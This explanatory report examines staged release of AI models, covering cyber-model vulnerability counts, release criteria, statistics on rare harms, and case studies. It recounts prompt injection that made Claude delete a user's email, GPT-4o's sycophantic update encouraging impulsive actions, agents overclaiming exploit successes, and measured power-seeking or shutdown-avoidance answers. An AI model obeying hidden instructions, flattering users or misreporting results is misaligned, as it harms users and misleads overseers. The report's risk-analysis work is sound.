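The number of previously unknown flaws comes from The Indian Express, and the number of critical reports also appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

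Press accounts confused these results. The headline of Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026) treats all 948 flaws as patched, and The Vanguard USA repeated a report that the software's owners had patched everything. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* claims only that its system generated patches for the 948 flaws, which maintainers still had to accept.

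OpenAI may not deserve credit even for the 61 patches. Another 299 of the flaws were under public discussion by the end of the run. Together these make 360, exactly the difference between the 948 flaws the model found and the 588 that were previously unknown. Most likely, other people had found those 360 independently, and their reports led to the 61 patches. If so, more than a third of the flaws a restricted model found were already known to somebody else.

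The exploits also needed human checking. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but 20 of those exploits used a different flaw from the one they were supposed to test. OpenAI's researchers now review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers. The review avoids wasting the maintainers' time but limits how fast OpenAI can report.

GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. It also found that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reported that Mozilla had patched the 81, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported only that many of them had been fixed.

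Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help, so the new findings show the limits of a single period of exclusive access. Mozilla probably removed many of the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would have found, but it had to repeat the work when a stronger model arrived.

Developers use the word "fixed" in different ways, as other OpenAI results show. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found a high-severity flaw in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, and that Google fixed it. OpenAI has also said that reviewers marked over 70,000 findings from its Codex Security tool as fixed, and that software automatically detected fixes for over 500,000 more, according to TestingCatalog. Outsiders can't compare those findings with Mozilla's repairs without knowing how serious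 they were or how many were real.

### Criticism of the reported figures

Nearly all these numbers come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic and OpenAI also withhold details until patches are available or have had time to spread. That protects users, but it means outsiders can't check the most important claims while people are still arguing about them.

In June 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

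Later data support his complaint about patches, though less strongly than in June. Maintainers have now patched hundreds of flaws, but most of those Anthropic reported remain open.

His suspicion of the data was partly right too. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that Anthropic's public list omitted the one catalogued flaw named in its launch announcement. Several patches also predated Anthropic's reports, so some maintainers had apparently found the flaws without its help. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes in September, but its detailed list showed 202. These discrepancies look more like poor record-keeping than fabrication, but they make the headline figures hard to trust without checking.

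Critics have also used the figures carelessly. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind these analyses, called it a "staggering failure" that Anthropic had 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in November. Those figures imply a repair rate of 0.6%, but maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The 217 includes only the fixes marked in the detailed list, which lags behind the dashboard's 629, and the 37,966 includes more than 30,000 possible flaws that the outside firms had not checked.

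Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding on its list before it reveals the details. When the details come out, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. Confirming that the flaw was real or serious still depends on the outside firms and the maintainers.

Schneier's claim about Mythos has less support. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. But those tests measure whole attacks, and Aisle's results with smaller models suggest that Mythos has a narrower advantage in finding individual flaws.

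GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over a general model looks larger. Using the same system on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but it directly tests how much a restricted model adds.

### Attacks during 2026

The number of software flaws disclosed each month more than doubled during the year, according to figures Google's threat-intelligence group published in October. ITPro reports that the number attackers exploited rose similarly. Both increases came in the same year that developers gave defenders early access.

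The increase in attacks does not mean early access failed. Attacks might have risen faster without it, because attackers were also getting better models. Some of the increase may even result from defenders' success at finding flaws, since published patches also help attackers.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let people read a site's database without logging in. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if defenders had found them first and fixed them in time. The low number is consistent with both explanations, and it excludes flaws that Anthropic has not yet published.

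No study has compared attacks on similar organisations with and without early access. Mosk's comparison of technology firms comes closest, but it counts flaws reported by outside researchers, not successful attacks. Once the flaws found through early access are fixed, developers could publish when each partner got access and which products it scanned. Researchers could then check whether attackers exploited those products less often than similar ones that partners had not scanned.

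### Support for the people who fix flaws

The models found flaws faster than people could check and fix them, so more access would mostly have added to the backlog. Developers can help more by paying for the checking and fixing.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to do this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that its grants will support patching, automated repair that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the fund consists of credits for Anthropic's models, which maintainers can use to draft patches but not to pay people to review those patches.

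OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that fits the problem better, in which engineers from OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits check findings before maintainers see them, then help write the patches. Proposed patches may already be helping Linux. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". But Linux has many paid developers, so a library maintained by one volunteer may need more than a draft patch.

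Anthropic is also putting more pressure on maintainers. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other flaws after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It argues that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping a flaw secret for months protects fewer people. The overlap in OpenAI's Linux results supports this.

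A shorter deadline works well when a company is slow because delay does it little harm, as in Arora and colleagues' model. It helps much less when a volunteer is slow because he has no time. If he couldn't fix a flaw in 90 days, he is unlikely to fix it in 30, and attackers will be able to read about it once the deadline passes. Anthropic has softened the rule somewhat. It will agree on a reporting rate with maintainers before sending large batches, include a patch where it can, and negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

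Users also need support. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to send engineers to hospitals and utilities, and those that are slow to update would benefit.

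## Deciding when to widen access, hold it or withdraw it

When a stage ends, the developer can widen access, hold it or withdraw it. An advancement criterion is a condition, set in advance, that determines which of these the developer does. Developers have mostly kept such conditions vague, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

A criterion should specify what the developer will measure, how many people will use the model and for how long, which result stops the release, and who may stop it. The measure depends on the purpose of the stage. A developer that wants to learn about harm should count harms, while one that wants to give defenders time to fix flaws should count how many they have fixed. With more users or a longer stage, the developer can expect to see rarer harms.

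The developer should decide beforehand what happens if evidence is missing. If missing data counts as a pass, a team can pass by not collecting it. The person who can stop the release shouldn't be the one who has promised a launch date, and pausing should take fewer signatures than resuming.

A developer should choose its tests for widening access before a stage begins. By the end, it has spent money and customers are waiting, and if it picks a test after seeing mixed results, it can usually find one that it passed. Nobody can foresee every problem, so the developer should still be free to add stricter conditions during the stage, but it should loosen them only if it gives its reasons.

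### What a small stage can detect

Suppose a harm affects a share p of users, and one user's risk doesn't depend on another's. Each user escapes it with probability 1 − p, so all n users in a stage escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the developer sees at least one case is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Users harmed | Chance of a case among 50 users | Among 1,000 | Among 30,000 | Users needed for a 95% chance |
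|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 26% | about 300,000 |

A pilot of 1,000 people would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. If the developer then released the product to 10 million people, about 1,000 of them would suffer it.

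The same formula works for tasks. If 1,000 people each give an AI agent 50 tasks, the developer can observe 50,000 tasks, which helps if the harm can occur at random in any of them. It helps much less if the harm depends on the user, for example on whether the user is in a mental-health crisis, because the developer has still observed only 1,000 people.

The developer also has to recognise that the cases it sees are related. Among 30,000 users, a harm that affects one in 10,000 would produce about three cases, which could easily look like unrelated accidents.

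### When nothing goes wrong

A developer can still learn something about the risk from a stage with no cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of what statisticians call the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

The rule follows from the same formula. The upper limit is the value of p that gives only a 5% chance of seeing no cases among n people, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

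*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. If none of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest, the true risk could still be as high as 3%. Similarly, if a pilot of 1,000 AI users produces no cases of harm, the upper limit on the risk is 0.3%, or 30,000 people out of 10 million. If one case appears, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of users, which is 0.47% for this pilot.

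These limits assume that early users resemble later ones, but they often don't. People who volunteer for a pilot may know more about computers and watch the product more closely, so a limit that applies to them may be far too low for everyone else.

The rule also assumes that every case happens during the stage and that the developer learns of it. A four-week pilot can't show an emotional dependence that takes six months to develop, and users may not report a harm or even notice it. If the developer learns of only a share r of the eventual cases during the stage, the limit becomes 3/(r × n). Suppose half the cases occur during the stage and users report a fifth of those. Then r is 0.1, and the limit for 1,000 users is 3% instead of 0.3%. Regulators face the same difficulty with vaccine side effects, and OpenAI faced it with misuse of GPT-2.

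General release itself raises the risk of attack, and a larger pilot cannot solve this problem. A criminal has little reason to build malicious websites for an agent with 1,000 users, and someone who knows how to get past its safeguards may wait until general release, when there are more potential victims. To learn about this risk beforehand, a developer has to pay people to attack the product or estimate how it will behave under far more attempts than the developer can test.

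### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making such estimates. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a model that refuses a dangerous request might still comply once in a million attempts. The researchers call the chance of compliance the query's elicitation probability, and they use it to measure risk even for queries that have never produced a harmful answer.

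Researchers estimate the probability that each query in a small test set will produce a dangerous response. The highest probability tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they fit a line to the ten most dangerous queries and extend it to predict the highest probability in a larger set.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the method's assumption, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Even a developer that had seen no harmful answers in its test would still have good reason to hold the release.

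The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For the most dangerous queries, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts this pattern under fairly general conditions.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer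 to widen access too soon.

A factor of ten is still a large error for a release decision, since it could be the difference between 100 harmed users and 1,000. Most of the tests also measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that also counted other useful answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

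The method also worked for behaviour that no attacker was trying to produce. The researchers gave a model many sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. But a model may choose differently when it has real tools than when it answers a quiz.

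The method's main limitation is that later queries must come from the same source as the test queries. It can account for more attempts, but it can't predict how attackers will adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest developers could also use the method during a release, updating the forecast as real queries arrive. A criterion could then require developers to hold access when the forecast for the next stage is too high, even if nobody has reported a harm yet.

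### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic used a small first stage to release a browser extension that lets its model Claude click buttons, fill in forms and read email. These abilities expose Claude to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message so that the agent will follow them without the user's knowledge. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read an email with a fake request from the security team to delete messages, and it deleted the user's email without asking.

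Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the first stage, which admitted 1,000 customers on its expensive Max plan. The company wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. These criteria protected the testers but made them less representative of later users. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some kinds of websites, including financial services, and by default Claude asked before taking risky actions such as making a purchase.

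Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic said it wanted these rates "much closer to zero" before wider release, but it did not set a numerical target.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic measured it with Claude acting without asking for confirmation, which the company didn't recommend, so the pilot's users were probably safer than the figure suggests. But the rate was still high for a product that reads people's email, and a general release would have been hard to justify.

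In November, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan. By then it was testing with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. In this test, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards, 7.6% against the newer Opus 4.5 with the same safeguards, and 1.4% against Opus 4.5 with better ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safeguards, not the new model.

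Anthropic acknowledged that an attack success rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk. If each attack independently had a 1.4% chance of succeeding, an agent that met 50 of them would have roughly a 50% chance of falling for at least one.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the last step, in 2026, when the company extended access to every paid plan. Anthropic had retired its first test because no attacks still worked against its newest models, and had switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. With all the safeguards on, none of these attacks worked against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% worked against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

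Anthropic also ran the harder test on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, and 16.7% of attacks succeeded. It had widened access that month based on a success rate of 1.4%. The company had also changed other details of the test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much a success rate depends on who designs the attacks. A criterion that requires a rate below 1% should therefore name the test, and the developer should keep adding attacks that it hasn't trained the model to resist.

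At general release, Anthropic also let Claude approve actions it judged safe, with a classifier checking each one first. Users could turn this off. The company had evidence for the classifier, but it gave the agent more freedom and widened access at the same time. If harm increases after two simultaneous changes, it is hard to tell which one caused it.

All these success rates come from Anthropic's own tests. The announcements don't include a count of attacks or harms among the pilot's users, so outsiders can't tell how much the 1,000 people contributed. They may have contributed a lot, since the company says it also trains Claude on attacks it finds by monitoring real use.

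### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a bad release that had looked good in small tests. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

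Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different people. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the new version because the users' response was positive.

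A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The excessive flattery was common enough for a small group to encounter, but OpenAI was measuring what people liked. People often like flattery, so that kind of test can't show that a model flatters them too much.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it hosts the model. But the one-day rollout left no time to learn from the first users before everyone had the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a harm to one user in 10,000 would have affected about 50,000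 people.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to add a sycophancy evaluation and, for some releases, an early phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. The new blocking rule is probably the most useful change, because in April the testers had noticed the problem but could not stop the release.

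### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024 was released without effective stages. CrowdStrike's software watches customers' computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program itself went first to the company's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent frequent smaller updates that specified the suspicious behavior the program should look for. These skipped the stages so customers would get protection quickly.

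On 19 July, CrowdStrike released one of these smaller updates at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines to come back online.

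CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of update that had 21 fields, when the program supplied only 20 values. In tests and in the first four updates of this type, the last field accepted anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The July update required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

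CrowdStrike had relied partly on the success of those four earlier updates. But none of them had used the faulty part of the program, so their success was no evidence that it worked, however many computers had installed them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a year of chat use without incidents as evidence that a model is safe with new tools.

This failure would have been easy to catch, because a fault that crashes nearly every computer shows up on the first few. By comparison, it takes about 30,000 users to find a harm that affects one user in 10,000. CrowdStrike now sends each such update to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups. After each step it waits and collects data, and it can reverse the update if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates. Waiting even an hour would delay protection against a new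 attack, but it could have kept millions of computers from crashing.

### Sample criteria for a browser agent

Suppose a company is about to release a browser agent like Anthropic's. It plans a four-week stage with 1,000 volunteers, then an eight-week stage with 30,000 people chosen to include users with little technical experience, and then general release. It might set these criteria for both stages. The numbers are illustrative.

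| Measure | Widen | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 new attacks by outside testers | No serious success and at most 15 minor ones | A serious success that the company blocks within 24 hours, or more than 15 minor ones | A serious attack that it can't block within 24 hours |
| Serious harm to a user, such as lost money or leaked data | No confirmed case | A case whose cause it finds within 48 hours, until it has fixed it | A case it can't explain within 48 hours, or one that recurs after the fix |
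| Actions nobody asked for, in 3,000 tasks picked at random from consenting users | At most 3 | 4 to 30 | More than 30 |
| 50 harmless mock attacks to test the monitoring | Staff notice at least 45 | Staff notice 30 to 44 | Staff notice fewer than 30 |
| Testers' judgement | No unresolved objection | A written objection with reasons | An objection that the safety lead considers urgent |

The engineer on duty could pause the agent without asking anyone. A safety lead outside the product team would decide whether to hold or withdraw it, and access could resume only after a panel that includes an outside tester agreed. The company would hold if any measurement were missing, and would restart the stage if it changed the model or gave the agent new powers. It would review every hold after 60 days and publish its decision, so that people outside the stage wouldn't wait indefinitely without an explanation.

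If testers made 3,000 attacks without a serious success, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such successes would be 0.1%, though only for attacks like those they tried. A large risk could also remain after the second stage. If nobody reported serious harm among 30,000 users, but the company expected to hear of only half the cases, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be one user in 5,000. Among 10 million users, that is up to 2,000 people. The company should decide beforehand whether it would accept that risk. If not, it could run a larger stage or keep the agent away from banks and other sensitive sites.

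Published criteria of this kind could also help to settle disputes with governments, such as the one over Fable 5.

### Using later groups for comparison

Counting what happens during a stage doesn't show whether access caused it. If attacks on early users increase, they may have increased for everyone. A developer that has to admit groups one after another can test this by admitting them in random order and comparing those who have access with those still waiting.

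Suppose a developer wants to give a security model to 40 water companies but can train staff at only ten at a time. It could use what medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial* (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019) explains that all the groups start without the treatment and switch to it at different times, in a random order, and none switches back.

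| Ten companies each | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Waiting | Access | Access | Access | Access |
| Group B | Waiting | Waiting | Access | Access | Access |
| Group C | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Access | Access |
| Group D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Access |

Suppose companies take 40 days on average to install a patch in month 1. In month 3, groups A and B, which have the model, take 25 days, while groups C and D, which are still waiting for it, take 34. A before-and-after comparison of groups A and B would suggest that the model saved 15 days. But the waiting companies also became six days faster, perhaps because of a new regulation, so a better estimate is nine days. More groups have access as time passes, so researchers must always separate the effect of access from the effect of time. Campbell and colleagues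 consider this the design's most important limitation.

The design also has practical drawbacks. Every group has to agree before the trial starts, and the results are weaker if groups or people drop out. In a trial of exercise for 171 dialysis patients at 15 clinics, researchers measured only 113 at all five time points. Another trial, which offered physical activities in 128 English villages, took nearly two years. An AI developer may not have that long before open models catch up.

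The groups may also affect one another. If group A finds a flaw in software that group D uses, the resulting patch protects group D before it has access. The comparison would then underestimate the benefit of access, so the design is better suited to questions about how fast an organisation works than to questions about shared software.

Some people think a random order is fair because everyone gets access eventually. Critics reply that a trial is unnecessary if organisers already know the treatment helps. Campbell and colleagues point out that an intervention people believe in can still be useless or harmful. A random order can also make a hospital in urgent danger wait behind a safer one, but the developer can avoid this by ranking applicants into broad priority groups and randomising within each.

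### An AI assistant for customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a staggered release whose order was not random. A software company introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies for its customer-support agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines. The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021.

Two practical limits slowed the release. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, which only two people could teach, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers chose who went to each session, partly to avoid leaving a team short of staff. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

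Agents with the assistant solved 2.5 customer problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 solved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got it had been solving 2.0 an hour beforehand, so part of the difference came from which agents the managers had chosen.

The researchers therefore compared each agent's change after getting access with changes among agents who didn't yet have it. They also adjusted for the month and each agent's experience. The estimated gain fell to 0.30 problems an hour, or about 15%.

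This method can still mislead if managers chose agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when the first person in a team got access, which should depend less on any one agent's ability, and found a larger gain of 0.55. They also looked at a small pilot in which the company had randomly chosen about half of 50 workers to get access. The 22 treated workers they could study improved about as much as those in the main sample, but the data didn't identify the pilot's control group, so the researchers had to compare the 22 with all the colleagues who had no access at the time. If the company had chosen agents for the training sessions at random, it would have had much stronger evidence with little extra effort.

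The effect also varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. A developer with a criterion based only on the average effect would have given the assistant to everyone. With separate results for each group, it could have widened access for new agents first and waited to do so for the best ones until it understood why the quality of their work had fallen.

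## What vaccination programmes show about finding rare harms

Vaccine trials, like the early stages of an AI release, are too small to reveal the rarest harms. Makers usually test a new vaccine on tens of thousands of people, and governments may then give it to millions within weeks. Regulators therefore keep looking for harms after approval and have found several that the trials missed.

### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

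On 13 April 2021, US officials recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, six weeks after regulators authorised it. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of a rare type of blood clot after more than 6.8 million doses. The clots were in veins that drain the brain, and the patients also had low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

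The company's main trial had randomly assigned 44,325 adults in equal numbers to the vaccine or a placebo, according to *Immune correlates analysis of antibody responses against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. Six cases in 6.8 million doses is about 0.9 per million. At that rate, the chance of even one case among the trial's roughly 22,000 vaccinated people was about 2%.

The first count was too low. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports 54 cases in 14.1 million doses given by the end of August, or 3.8 per million. At that rate, the trial had about an 8% chance of including a case and would have needed about 780,000 vaccinated people for a 95% chance.

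One case did occur during the trial, in a man under 50 (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). But researchers can learn very little from a single case. *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers*, a South African study of the same vaccine, reported one woman in her thirties with a clot in a brain vein. That was 2.8 times the number expected among women of her age, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 15.4, so the true risk could have been well below normal or many times higher.

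### How scattered cases become a signal

A signal is a pattern of cases suspicious enough to investigate. Signals often first appear in passive reports, which doctors and patients send in on their own initiative. VAERS, the US system for these reports, can pick up very rare events because it covers the whole country. But *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues, 2026) explains that passive reporting requires someone to suspect the vaccine, have a way to report the case and be willing to do so. A doctor who diagnoses meningitis months after a vaccination is unlikely to connect the two.

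Analysts can search passive reports for a signal without knowing how many people received each vaccine. They compare the share of one vaccine's reports that mention a condition with the share for other vaccines. *Profiling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events by Statistical and Ontological Analysis* found that reports about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine were 6.8 times as likely to mention clotting as reports about all other vaccines. The data run to the end of 2021, so news coverage of the pause may have inflated the ratio.

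In active surveillance, officials look for cases themselves. Giambrone, Zansky and colleagues (2013) describe an example from New York State in *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Surveillance during National Influenza Vaccination Campaign, New York, USA, 2009*. Guillain-Barré syndrome is a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The state set up a reporting network of neurologists and 150 hospital neurology units, then checked the network's reports against hospital discharge records. Of the cases found, 81 were in both sources, 10 were only in the network's reports and 49 were only in the discharge records.

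If the two sources found cases independently, about six more cases (10 × 49 ÷ 81) appeared in neither. The network had therefore reported 91 of roughly 146 cases, or 62%, even though the state had set it up for this purpose.

Investigators also need the background rate, which is how often a condition occurs without the vaccine. When millions of people get a vaccine, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence.

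### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, army recruits in New Jersey caught an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an account by two insiders, one of whom, Sencer, ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the public-health agency in charge. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Its centre for monitoring side effects soon received reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

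*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives a background rate of 0.81 to 1.89 cases per 100,000 people a year. Among 45 million people, that means about 40 to 100 cases in any six weeks. The same paper puts the excess after the 1976 vaccine at about ten cases per million, or 450 among 45 million people, far too many to be a coincidence. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* describes an earlier trial of a version of the vaccine in 3,000 people. A trial that size had at most a 3% chance of including one of these extra cases.

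Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. By then they had found no sign that swine flu was spreading, so even a small risk outweighed the benefit. Sencer and Millar argue that the benefit would have far outweighed the risk if the virus had been circulating. They are defending their own programme, but their point is sound. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have avoided the harm. Other officials feared that influenza would then spread faster than they could vaccinate people.

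### Rotavirus in 1999

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. US regulators approved the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, a few vaccinated infants in the trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The cases were too few to show a statistically significant risk, but officials listed it as a possible side effect and set up a search for it in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS).

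By July 1999 VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception, and officials suspended the vaccine. They then ran a case-control study comparing infants with and without intussusception, and found a higher risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination. The maker withdrew the vaccine on 15 October. By then there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

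The timing of the cases made the harm much easier to see. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* estimates that the vaccine caused about 10 extra cases per 100,000 infants, while 18 to 56 infants per 100,000 have the condition in their first year anyway. The extra cases could easily go unnoticed over a year, but in a two-week period the background is only about one or two cases per 100,000.

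Makers of the next rotavirus vaccines ran trials large enough to rule out a risk of one in 10,000. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies in some countries later found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. A trial would need 150,000 to 300,000 vaccinated infants for a 95% chance of including at least one of these extra cases.

### Dengue in the Philippines

In early 2016 the Philippines began giving Dengvaxia, the first dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren aged nine and ten. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, reported that the vaccine might increase the risk of severe dengue in children who had never been infected. The government suspended the programme, which had by then reached over 830,000 children, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

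*Dengue Vaccine*, US guidance from 2021, reports that about 2% of vaccinated children with no earlier dengue infection were hospitalised with dengue within five years, compared with 1% of similar children given a placebo. The difference was not statistically significant because the groups were small. The risk peaked in the third year. A second dengue infection can be worse than the first, and the vaccine probably acted like a silent first infection, so a vaccinated child's first real infection behaved like a second.

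Sanofi had obtained its first licences after two large trials with a single season of disease surveillance. *Is new dengue vaccine efficacy data a relief or cause for concern?* adds that researchers took too few blood samples at the start to analyse children with earlier infections separately from those without.

An overall average can hide this kind of harm. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 children have had dengue before, and the vaccine cuts hospital admissions among them from 160 to 40. If it also doubles admissions among the other 2,000 from 20 to 40, the total still falls from 180 to 80. In the Philippines, an estimated 15% to 20% of the vaccinated children, or about 125,000 to 166,000, had never had dengue.

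### Clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine

In March 2021, about two months after Britain began using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, several European countries suspended it because of reports of unusual blood clots. Most resumed within weeks, and many then limited it to older people.

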